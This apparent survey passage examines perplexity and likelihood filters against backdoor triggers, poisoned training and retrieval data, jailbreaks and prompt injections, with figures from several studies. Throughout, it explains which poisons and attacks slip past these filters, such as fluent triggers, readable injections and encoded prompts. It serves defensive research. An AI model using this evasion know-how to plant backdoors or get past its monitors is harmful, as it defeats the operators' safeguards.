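|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | |
| cf | 70 | 350 |
| 3D | 380 | 40 |
| movie | 510 | −90 |

With a threshold of 100, the method deletes only "cf". Deleting "movie" raises the perplexity, because the sentence needs that word.

The test compares a sentence with a near copy of itself, so the sentence's topic and style affect both perplexities and partly cancel, much as they do in a likelihood ratio. They don't cancel completely because the score is the difference between the two perplexities, not their ratio. A word that makes the perplexity 1.5 times as high adds 20 points to a plain sentence with a perplexity of 40, but 200 points to an unusual one with a perplexity of 400. With a fixed threshold, the filter will therefore delete more words from unusual sentences.

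Qi and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, offensive tweets and news stories, using two older kinds of classifier. They measured the *attack success rate*, or how often the model classifies an input containing the trigger as the attacker wanted. The method cut this rate by 56 percentage points on average, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by only about one point. It worked much better against inserted words, where the average rate fell from 95% to 33%, than against inserted sentences, where it fell from nearly 100% to 62%.

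One of their experiments shows where the remaining successes came from. The method deleted the trigger word from 690 of 912 poisoned film-review sentences, and the attack then succeeded in 18% of them. In the other 222 sentences, it left the trigger in place, and the attack succeeded every time, even if the method deleted other words.

An inserted sentence is harder to remove because its words fit together. Deleting one of them usually makes the text less fluent, which gives that word a low suspicion score. *RAP* (2021), which presents a rival defence, reports that ONION handles rare inserted words well but fails when the trigger is a natural sentence. Qi and colleagues' partial success with sentences may come from cases where deleting a word or two broke the trigger.

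Results also depended on the kind of poison in more recent tests. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), attacks on a news classification task still succeeded about 26% to 100% of the time after ONION filtering.

Developers can also run ONION on training data, deleting suspicious words before a model learns from them. But a document of 1,000 words requires 1,001 perplexity calculations, each over roughly 1,000 words. That is practical for a small fine-tuning set, but hardly for a pretraining collection.

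### Screening retrieved texts in two halves

A cheaper method is to split each text once. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, designed a filter called RAGuard for systems that retrieve texts from a database. It divides every retrieved text into two halves, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and uses GPT-2 to calculate the average negative log-probability $f$ of each. It then takes the difference between the halves and the larger of the two scores:

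$$\mathrm{PD}(R) = f(R_1) - f(R_2), \qquad \mathrm{PM}(R) = \max\{f(R_1),\, f(R_2)\}$$

The difference between the two halves' scores can expose poison that their average would miss. A text whose halves score 3 and 6 has the same average as one whose halves both score 4.5, but only the first has an awkward join between fluent and clumsy writing. If both halves are clumsy, the difference may be small, but the larger score will be high.

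RAGuard sets its thresholds using 1,000 texts drawn at random from the database. It flags a text if its difference is in the lowest or highest 2.5% for that sample, or if its larger score is in the top 2.5%. It also flags texts that are unusually similar to the user's question, since an attacker has to make a poisoned text resemble the question for the search to find it. The system retrieves 15 texts instead of the usual five, removes the flagged ones, and gives the model the best five that remain.

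Cheng and colleagues planted five poisoned texts for each of 100 questions in five collections. The table gives the range across the collections. The middle column is for the attack they considered most effective, and the last is for databases without poison.

| Filter | Poisoned texts missed | Clean texts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 37–59% | 14–22% |
| Perplexity in windows | 27–29% | 5–14% |
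| RAGuard | 3–8% | 2–6% |

When RAGuard's parts were tested separately on three collections, the two perplexity rules alone missed 11% to 35% of the poisoned texts, and the similarity rule alone missed 31% to 80%. The perplexity rules catch texts with one clumsy part, and the similarity rule can catch fluent texts that copy the question too closely. A fluent text that is only moderately similar to the question would pass both kinds of rule. A very repetitive text might also pass, because RAGuard treats a low maximum perplexity as normal.

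RAGuard flags a text if any rule applies, so adding a rule can't reduce the number of clean texts it removes. Yet in the same attack, a version with only the difference and similarity rules removed 40% to 46% of clean texts, while the full version, with one more rule, removed 3% to 10%. Those figures can't both be right for the same texts and thresholds. The similarity threshold is also puzzling, because nearly all the texts that a search returns should be more similar to the question than 97.5% of a random sample. The comparison with whole-text perplexity is plausible, but the exact error rates need an independent check.

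A larger scoring model did not produce a better filter. A model with 1.3 billion parameters missed slightly more poison than one with 560 million, and GPT-2 generally did best. The comparison is small, but it agrees with the image experiments in which a closer fit to the data often failed to improve detection.

A retrieval filter can miss some poisoned texts without much harm. On one collection, RAGuard missed 7.6% of them. If those misses were independent, the chance that at least one of five poisoned texts would get through is about 33%. The model still answered 97% of that collection's questions correctly, presumably because the other texts usually outweighed the false one. Without a defence, it answered none correctly. Accuracy began to fall when there were more than seven poisoned texts per question, since most questions had no more than five relevant clean texts.

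### A percentile threshold for Hindi

In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a simpler filter to clean training data for Hindi text classifiers. They measured the perplexity of clean Hindi sentences under a language model and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. They then removed every training example above the threshold and retrained the classifier.

They did this separately with GPT-2, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2. Using a percentile adapts the threshold to each model and to Hindi, but it requires clean text in the right language. The filter also removes about 5% of similar clean text by design. If developers removed every example that any of the three models flagged, they would lose between 5% and 15% of that clean text.

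The table gives the average attack success rate over three datasets and three classifiers. The attackers tried to poison 10% of each training set.

| Trigger | No filter | GPT-2 | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon word | 53% | 31% | 23% | 31% |
| Added sentence | 62% | 42% | 37% | 26% |

The filter helped against both kinds of trigger, though a different scoring model worked best for each. But a substantial share of the attacks still succeeded in every case.

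It is unclear why the filter worked as well as it did. The uncommon words raised perplexity by only 0.57 on average and the added sentences by 1.16, so the poisoned text was nearly as fluent as the original. Such small increases should push few examples over a threshold that 95% of clean text stays below, unless the clean scores are very close together. Layek and colleagues don't report what share of the poison the filter removed, or how accurate the retrained classifiers were on clean text. Removing the same number of examples at random and retraining would show how much of the improvement came from the filter's choice of examples.

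### When the poison reads better than the clean text

Both ONION and the Hindi filter rely on poison making text less predictable. Fluent poison may not do this, and can even have lower perplexity than clean text. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) found in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* that planted answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones. The clean answers came from other parts of the training set, so differences in subject or task may account for some of the gap. A filter that removes high-perplexity answers would still tend to remove the clean ones first.

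Perplexity did no better on *reasoning traces*, the steps a model writes out while working towards an answer. In *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), a threshold that removed 15% of poisoned traces also removed 18% of clean ones.

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 100,000 traces, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter has the same two rates. It removes 15 poisoned traces and 17,982 clean ones, 17,997 in all. The next table compares this with deleting 17,997 traces at random.

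| | Poisoned traces | Clean traces |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 99,900 |
| Left by the filter | 85 | 81,918 |
| Left by random deletion, on average | 82 | 81,921 |

The filter leaves three more poisoned traces than random deletion would, and the poisoned share of the set rises from 0.100% to 0.104%. Reading the flagged traces by hand would not help either, because a reviewer would have to read about 1,200 of them to find each poisoned one, compared with 1,000 if the traces were picked at random.

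Deleting a fraction of a dataset at random removes, on average, the same fraction of the poison and of the clean data. So however rare the poison is, a filter beats random deletion only if its detection rate is higher than its false positive rate.

The test behind these rates used only 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces, so a difference of three could easily be chance and doesn't show that perplexity reliably favours this kind of poison. But the scores of the poisoned and clean traces overlapped heavily, and there is no sign that perplexity helped to find the poison at this threshold.

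Developers can also use perplexity to check a trained model for poisoning, instead of checking its data. Thota and Nilizadeh tested this on summarization models as a baseline for their own method. They made small edits to the opening sentences of documents, keeping the meaning intact, and measured the relative change in perplexity under each model. The change was about 3% for clean models and 6% to 9% for poisoned ones. The scores overlapped, and the check caught only 55% to 68% of the poisoned models. It can still be useful to someone who downloads a finished model and never sees the training data.

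### Judging a filter by what it leaves

A filter that removes most of the poisoned documents may still leave enough to do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were no harder to poison with a fixed number of documents, even though they were trained on far more text and the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of it.

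Poisoning 250 documents was enough to create a backdoor at every model size, but poisoning 100 was not. For the largest model, the 250 were only 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Poisoned documents can have a high average perplexity even when this many of them would pass a filter. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 documents, of which 750 have a perplexity of 390 and 250 have a perplexity of 30. Their average is 300, far above an average of 20 for clean text. A threshold of 100 would remove the 750 high-perplexity documents and leave 250, the same number that was enough in the experiments. To leave only 100, the filter would have to catch 90% of the poisoned documents.

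The same reasoning applies to the 85 poisoned traces in the earlier example. Removing clean traces leaves all 85 in the training data and makes them a larger share of it.

The experiments by Souly and colleagues show that even a tiny share of poisoned text can be harmful, so the percentage of poison removed is a poor measure of safety unless one also knows how much there was to begin with. The experiments don't show that a perplexity filter would have missed the poison, since the documents in the main experiment contained hundreds of random tokens, which such a filter should find easily. They also don't establish that 250 poisoned documents are enough for every kind of backdoor, or that the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers usually add later.

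A retrieved poisoned text competes with a handful of clean texts on the same question, so adding clean texts dilutes it. In the experiments on training, however, adding clean data gave little protection.

### The cost in clean data

A stricter threshold leaves less poison but removes more clean text, and when poison is rare, it removes far more clean text than poison. The 13-billion-parameter model in the pretraining experiments was trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000. A threshold at the 95th percentile of clean text would remove roughly 13 billion clean tokens. Even if it caught every poisoned document, it would discard about 31,000 clean tokens for each poisoned token.

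The 5% loss matters because the filter removes the least predictable text; losing a random 5% would do little harm. Developers face the same problem when they use perplexity to select pretraining text for quality. They commonly score web pages with a model trained on text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and keep the pages with low perplexity. This removes a lot of garbled text, but it also favours pages that resemble an encyclopedia over dialect, poetry, technical notation and subjects that few people write about. The disfavoured text may be accurate and well written, and because it is rare, the collection may contain little that could replace it.

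ONION provides direct evidence of this bias on a small scale. The clean words it deleted by mistake were mostly rare. In a ranking of words from most to least common, their average position was about 637,000, compared with 148,000 for all words in the film-review dataset.

The deletions may also have lowered accuracy on clean text. Qi and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of clean words deleted and the classifier's accuracy. But their figures imply that the classifier was right on about 82% of the clean sentences that lost at least one word, compared with 90% of those that lost none. Because 71% of the sentences lost no words, a drop confined to the others would look small in the overall average. The deletions need not be the cause, since sentences with rare words may be harder to classify anyway.

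Quality filters and poison filters also have different aims for low-perplexity text. Menus and repeated boilerplate can have very low perplexity because they are simple, so a quality filter may need to remove text at both extremes of perplexity. That would catch some strangely repetitive text but miss fluent poison with ordinary perplexity.

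## Better scores, and the limit on any single score

The explanations for the image results also suggest ways to improve a perplexity filter. If the most likely inputs are atypical, a filter should flag very low perplexity as well as high perplexity. If simple text gets low perplexity whatever its source, a second model can help correct for simplicity. If the model has learned the wrong distribution, examples of what the filter should catch may fix it. Researchers have tried the last two ideas on text, but mostly not on adversarial prompts.

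### Flagging low perplexity too

A two-sided filter applies the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues to one prompt at a time. The operator measures the average negative log-probability per token of ordinary prompts, and the filter flags any prompt whose own average is too far above or below that value. If ordinary prompts average 4.5 bits per token and the tolerance is 2.5 bits, the filter flags perplexities below 4 and above 128. It would catch the passage repeated ten times, which had a perplexity of about 1.5.

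*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that attacks adapted to a perplexity filter ended up with perplexities well below those of natural prompts, which is a reason to include the lower limit.

No published study seems to have tested a two-sided perplexity threshold on prompts. Cheng and colleagues' filter for retrieved texts has a two-sided rule, but applies it to the difference between a text's two halves, so a uniformly repetitive text would pass. NVIDIA's rule for long, fluent prompts is in effect a lower limit on perplexity that rises with length. For a prompt of length 2,000, it flags any perplexity below about 22.

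Neither limit would stop a jailbreak with ordinary perplexity, like many of the fluent ones that never triggered the detector in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

### Comparing two language models

A likelihood ratio compares two models' scores for the same text, so the text's entropy cancels on average. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) applied this to requests for dialogue systems. Its background model was trained on requests in which some words had been replaced with random ones.

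Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used a general language model as the reference and a copy of it fine-tuned on familiar texts as the main model:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{general}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

A high score marks a text as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for three collections of requests, measured with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The middle column comes from a rerun of the 2019 approach.

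| Familiar requests | Likelihood | Background model | General model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

On CLINC150, however, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar requests also flagged 38% of the familiar ones.

In the most dramatic result, long newsgroup posts were the familiar data and sentences from film reviews were the unfamiliar data. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 and the ratio had one of 1.000. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of likelihood to the difference in length. Perplexity already corrects for much of that difference, so the result doesn't show that a ratio would beat a perplexity filter.

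The ratio can also do worse than likelihood. On text messages, with a model fine-tuned only on legitimate ones, it detected spam with an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for likelihood. Spammers often misspell words on purpose, which makes a message improbable under both models. The same thing could happen with a gibberish attack string, as in this invented example:

| Text sent to a bank's assistant | Fine-tuned model | General model | Difference |
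|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a bank account | 2.5 bits per token | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Fluent question about gardening | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Random characters | 12.0 | 12.2 | −0.2 |

A perplexity filter would flag the random characters first, but the ratio ranks the gardening question as stranger. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of input would need both scores.

The ratio did worse on short questions. For a model specialized in mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.130 on general yes/no questions, so it usually ranked them as more familiar than mathematics problems. Scoring the model's answer instead of the question raised the AUROC to 0.614. In six comparisons with mathematics and law models, the ratio computed on the answer was the only one of four variants whose AUROC was always above 0.5.

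None of these tests used jailbreaks. The ratio measures whether a text belongs to a narrow subject, which is useful for a bank's assistant. A general chatbot has no such subject. Even at the bank, a jailbreak about banking could still score like ordinary banking text.

### Correcting for an unusual subject

Detectors of machine-written text face a similar problem, because they treat low perplexity as a sign of a machine. A machine's answer about a capybara that is an astrophysicist can have high perplexity simply because the request was odd. *DACTYL* (2025) describes a method called Binoculars that corrects for this by using a second model to estimate how hard the text is to predict:

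$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_1(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_v p_1(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log p_2(v \mid x_{<i})}$$

The numerator is the text's log-perplexity under one model. The denominator is the second model's average surprisal at the first model's predictions, taken over every possible next token $v$. If the capybara answer has a numerator of 4 and a denominator of 5, and a plainer machine answer has 2.4 and 3, both score 0.8. A human text with 3.3 and 3 scores 1.1.

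*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) explains how detecting machine-written text goes wrong without such a correction. The best test compares how probable a text is if a machine wrote it with how probable it is if a person did. Perplexity only approximates the first probability, so it misjudges fluent, formal human writing. A prompt filter has the opposite problem, because it estimates how probable a text is among ordinary prompts but not among attacks.

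A compressor could also serve as the reference, as it did for images, but no published prompt filter seems to use one. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured GPT-2 perplexity and gzip compression on text but did not combine them. Machine-written text had a lower average perplexity than human text (30.2 compared with 40.0) but compressed less well, to 58.7% of its original size compared with 54.1%. Subtracting compressed size from the model's negative log-likelihood would therefore widen the gap between the averages. We don't know whether this would help detect attacks, and gzip can find few patterns in a short prompt.

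### Training on what the filter should catch

On the misfit view, training should lower the likelihood of inputs that don't belong. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a general version called *Outlier Exposure*, which adds a penalty for outliers to the usual training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[\mathcal{L}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}]$$

For a density model, the penalty pushes the log-likelihoods of outliers below those of familiar inputs. For a classifier, it pushes the model to give all classes equal probability when the input is an outlier, so that low confidence becomes a better sign that an input is unfamiliar. Text classifiers have been trained this way, with sentences from Wikipedia as the outliers, and tested on other kinds of unfamiliar text.

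| Familiar text | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Questions (TREC) | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.616 | 0.893 |

The gains were large and extended to text the classifiers had not seen in training. But these detectors used a classifier's confidence, not perplexity. The outliers also had to be varied. When the researchers trained an image classifier with distorted, noisy images as outliers, it memorized the distortion and detected new kinds of anomaly no better than before. A prompt filter trained only on gibberish strings might fail similarly on other attacks.

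The spam tests by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues are closer to a likelihood filter. In one version, they fine-tuned the reference model on spam, so the ratio compared a model of spam with a model of legitimate messages. The table gives the AUROC and, for comparison, that of RoBERTa, an older language model trained as an ordinary spam classifier.

| Messages | Ratio without spam examples | Ratio with spam examples | RoBERTa classifier |
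|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Enron emails | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Examples of spam helped most where the general reference had done worst. But an operator who has those examples has little reason to prefer a likelihood score, because an ordinary classifier works about as well.

### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan built a filter that uses no probabilities. Common tokenizers build their vocabularies by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of symbols, so frequent words get their own tokens. A ciphered text contains few familiar strings, so the tokenizer breaks it into many short pieces. The filter divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags a prompt if the result is too low. In one example, a passage averaged 4.8 characters per token in English and 2.1 in cipher. Their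 threshold for GPT-4o's tokenizer was 2.92.

The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts and on versions of each in five encodings: binary, Base64, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. Accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%, depending on the tokenizer. The thresholds were chosen on the same data, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

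For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings, probably because most of the errors were false alarms on the ordinary prompts, which all the comparisons share. If so, the false positive rate was roughly 0.4% to 1.2%, which would still produce many false alarms if attacks are rare.

The filter adds almost no computation, because a language model has to tokenize each prompt anyway. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens, so it can be run over a sliding window to check for an encoded passage inside a normal prompt.

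The characters-per-token filter has trouble with Chinese and Arabic, which also have few characters per token. To address this, Zychlinski and Kainan identify such scripts with GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single character into several tokens. They did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic. The filter can't detect a jailbreak in plain English, because its words split into tokens the same way as those in any other English text. Their dataset had no machine-generated attack strings, so the filter's accuracy on those is unknown.

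### Detectors that use many quantities

Two detectors from 2026 use more of the information inside a generative model. Bomatter and colleagues use a continuous flow to map an image back to a noise vector. For a familiar image, the vector's 3,072 values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic tests whether the values follow that distribution, and another tests for repeating patterns among them. The method converts each statistic to a percentile among familiar images and takes the higher of the two, so it can score a single image. The table compares its AUROC with those of other scores from the same flow.

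| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | PNG correction | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |

The noise test did best on all four pairs, though it was weak at telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. It also wrongly flagged some familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow left traces of those backgrounds in the noise. The researchers tested only images, and an ordinary language model has no equivalent noise vector.

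*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a *probabilistic circuit*, a network that builds a complicated distribution by adding and multiplying simpler ones. Each node gives a likelihood for some part of the input. The detector averages these likelihoods over a batch and measures how far the averages are from the values the circuit predicts for familiar data.

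On five tabular datasets, with a target false positive rate of 5%, the new detector detected 72% of unfamiliar batches of ten and 99% of batches of 100, compared with 35% and 61% for the typicality test. But it detected only 4% of single unfamiliar inputs, about the same as its false positive rate. Another comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of only 37% for batches of ten, apparently with the same kinds of node, so the exact figures are uncertain. The method works with discrete data, but its tests covered only tables and handwritten digits. For text, it would suit monitoring a stream of prompts better than judging each one.

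Measuring more quantities does not remove every blind spot. For example, the circuit detector can't distinguish two sources if each chosen node has the same average likelihood for both.

### Why every score has a blind spot

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved a limit on detectors that score one input at a time. For any score that gives different inputs the same value often enough, there is an unfamiliar distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing, even if the score is computed from the exact familiar distribution.

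Suppose ordinary users send four prompts equally often, all with a perplexity of 20, and an attacker sends only the fourth.

| Rule | Ordinary prompts blocked | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block perplexity above 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Block perplexity above 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Block perplexity below 10 or above 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Block half of all prompts at random | 50% | 50% |
| Block the fourth prompt | 25% | 100% |

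All four prompts have the same perplexity, so no rule based only on perplexity can block a larger share of attacks than of ordinary prompts. The last rule does better by using the text itself and knowledge of what the attacker sends.

The general proof works in the same way. Let $p$ be the familiar distribution and $\phi(x)$ the score.

1. Group the inputs by score. Drawing an input from $p$ is then equivalent to drawing a score $s$ and then an input from the group with that score.
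2. In groups with more than one possible input, choose a subset $A_s$ that contains some but not all of the group's probability. Make its members less likely by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1:

$$q(x \mid s) = \begin{cases} \lambda\,p(x \mid s)/C_s & \text{if } x \in A_s \\ p(x \mid s)/C_s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad C_s = \lambda P(A_s \mid s) + 1 - P(A_s \mid s)$$

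3. Leave the probability of each score unchanged. The new distribution $q$ differs from $p$, because $\lambda/C_s$ is less than 1 and the chosen inputs have become rarer.
4. The scores have the same distribution under $p$ and $q$, so any rule based on them flags the same share of both. The detection rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is 0.5.

In the example, let $A_s$ be the first three prompts and $\lambda$ be 0.01. Then $C_s$ is 0.2575, and the attacker sends the fourth prompt about 97% of the time. Counting how often each prompt appears would reveal the attack quickly, but a batch of perplexities would not, because they would all still be 20.

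The proof requires some inputs to share a score. An operator could avoid that condition by giving every text a unique score, but would still have to know which scores to block.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also give a continuous example, in which points come from a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at zero and the sign of the second coordinate is flipped whenever the two signs differ. Every point keeps its distance from the centre and therefore its density, so neither likelihood nor the typicality test can detect the change. Checking whether the signs match would give an AUROC of 0.75, since they match for every point in the altered set and for half of the originals. But that check would be useless against a change that did not affect the signs.

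The theorem shows that each such score has a blind spot, but not every attack has to fall into it, so a filter can still work very well against a specified class of inputs. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the perplexity filter caught most of the gibberish attacks and none of the readable ones. If an operator can describe the attacks well enough to estimate their probabilities, a likelihood ratio between attacks and ordinary prompts is the best possible score for telling them apart.

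The class may have to be quite narrow. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) tested a GPT-2 perplexity threshold on poisoned texts for retrieval systems. The researchers generated some of the poison for a medical collection, using a published attack's template, and the threshold missed only 6.2% of it, with an AUROC of 0.993. The threshold missed all of the original attack's passages, although the AUROC there was 0.773 or 0.729, depending on whether each passage began with the user's question. Those passages tended to have higher perplexity than clean text, but none crossed the threshold.
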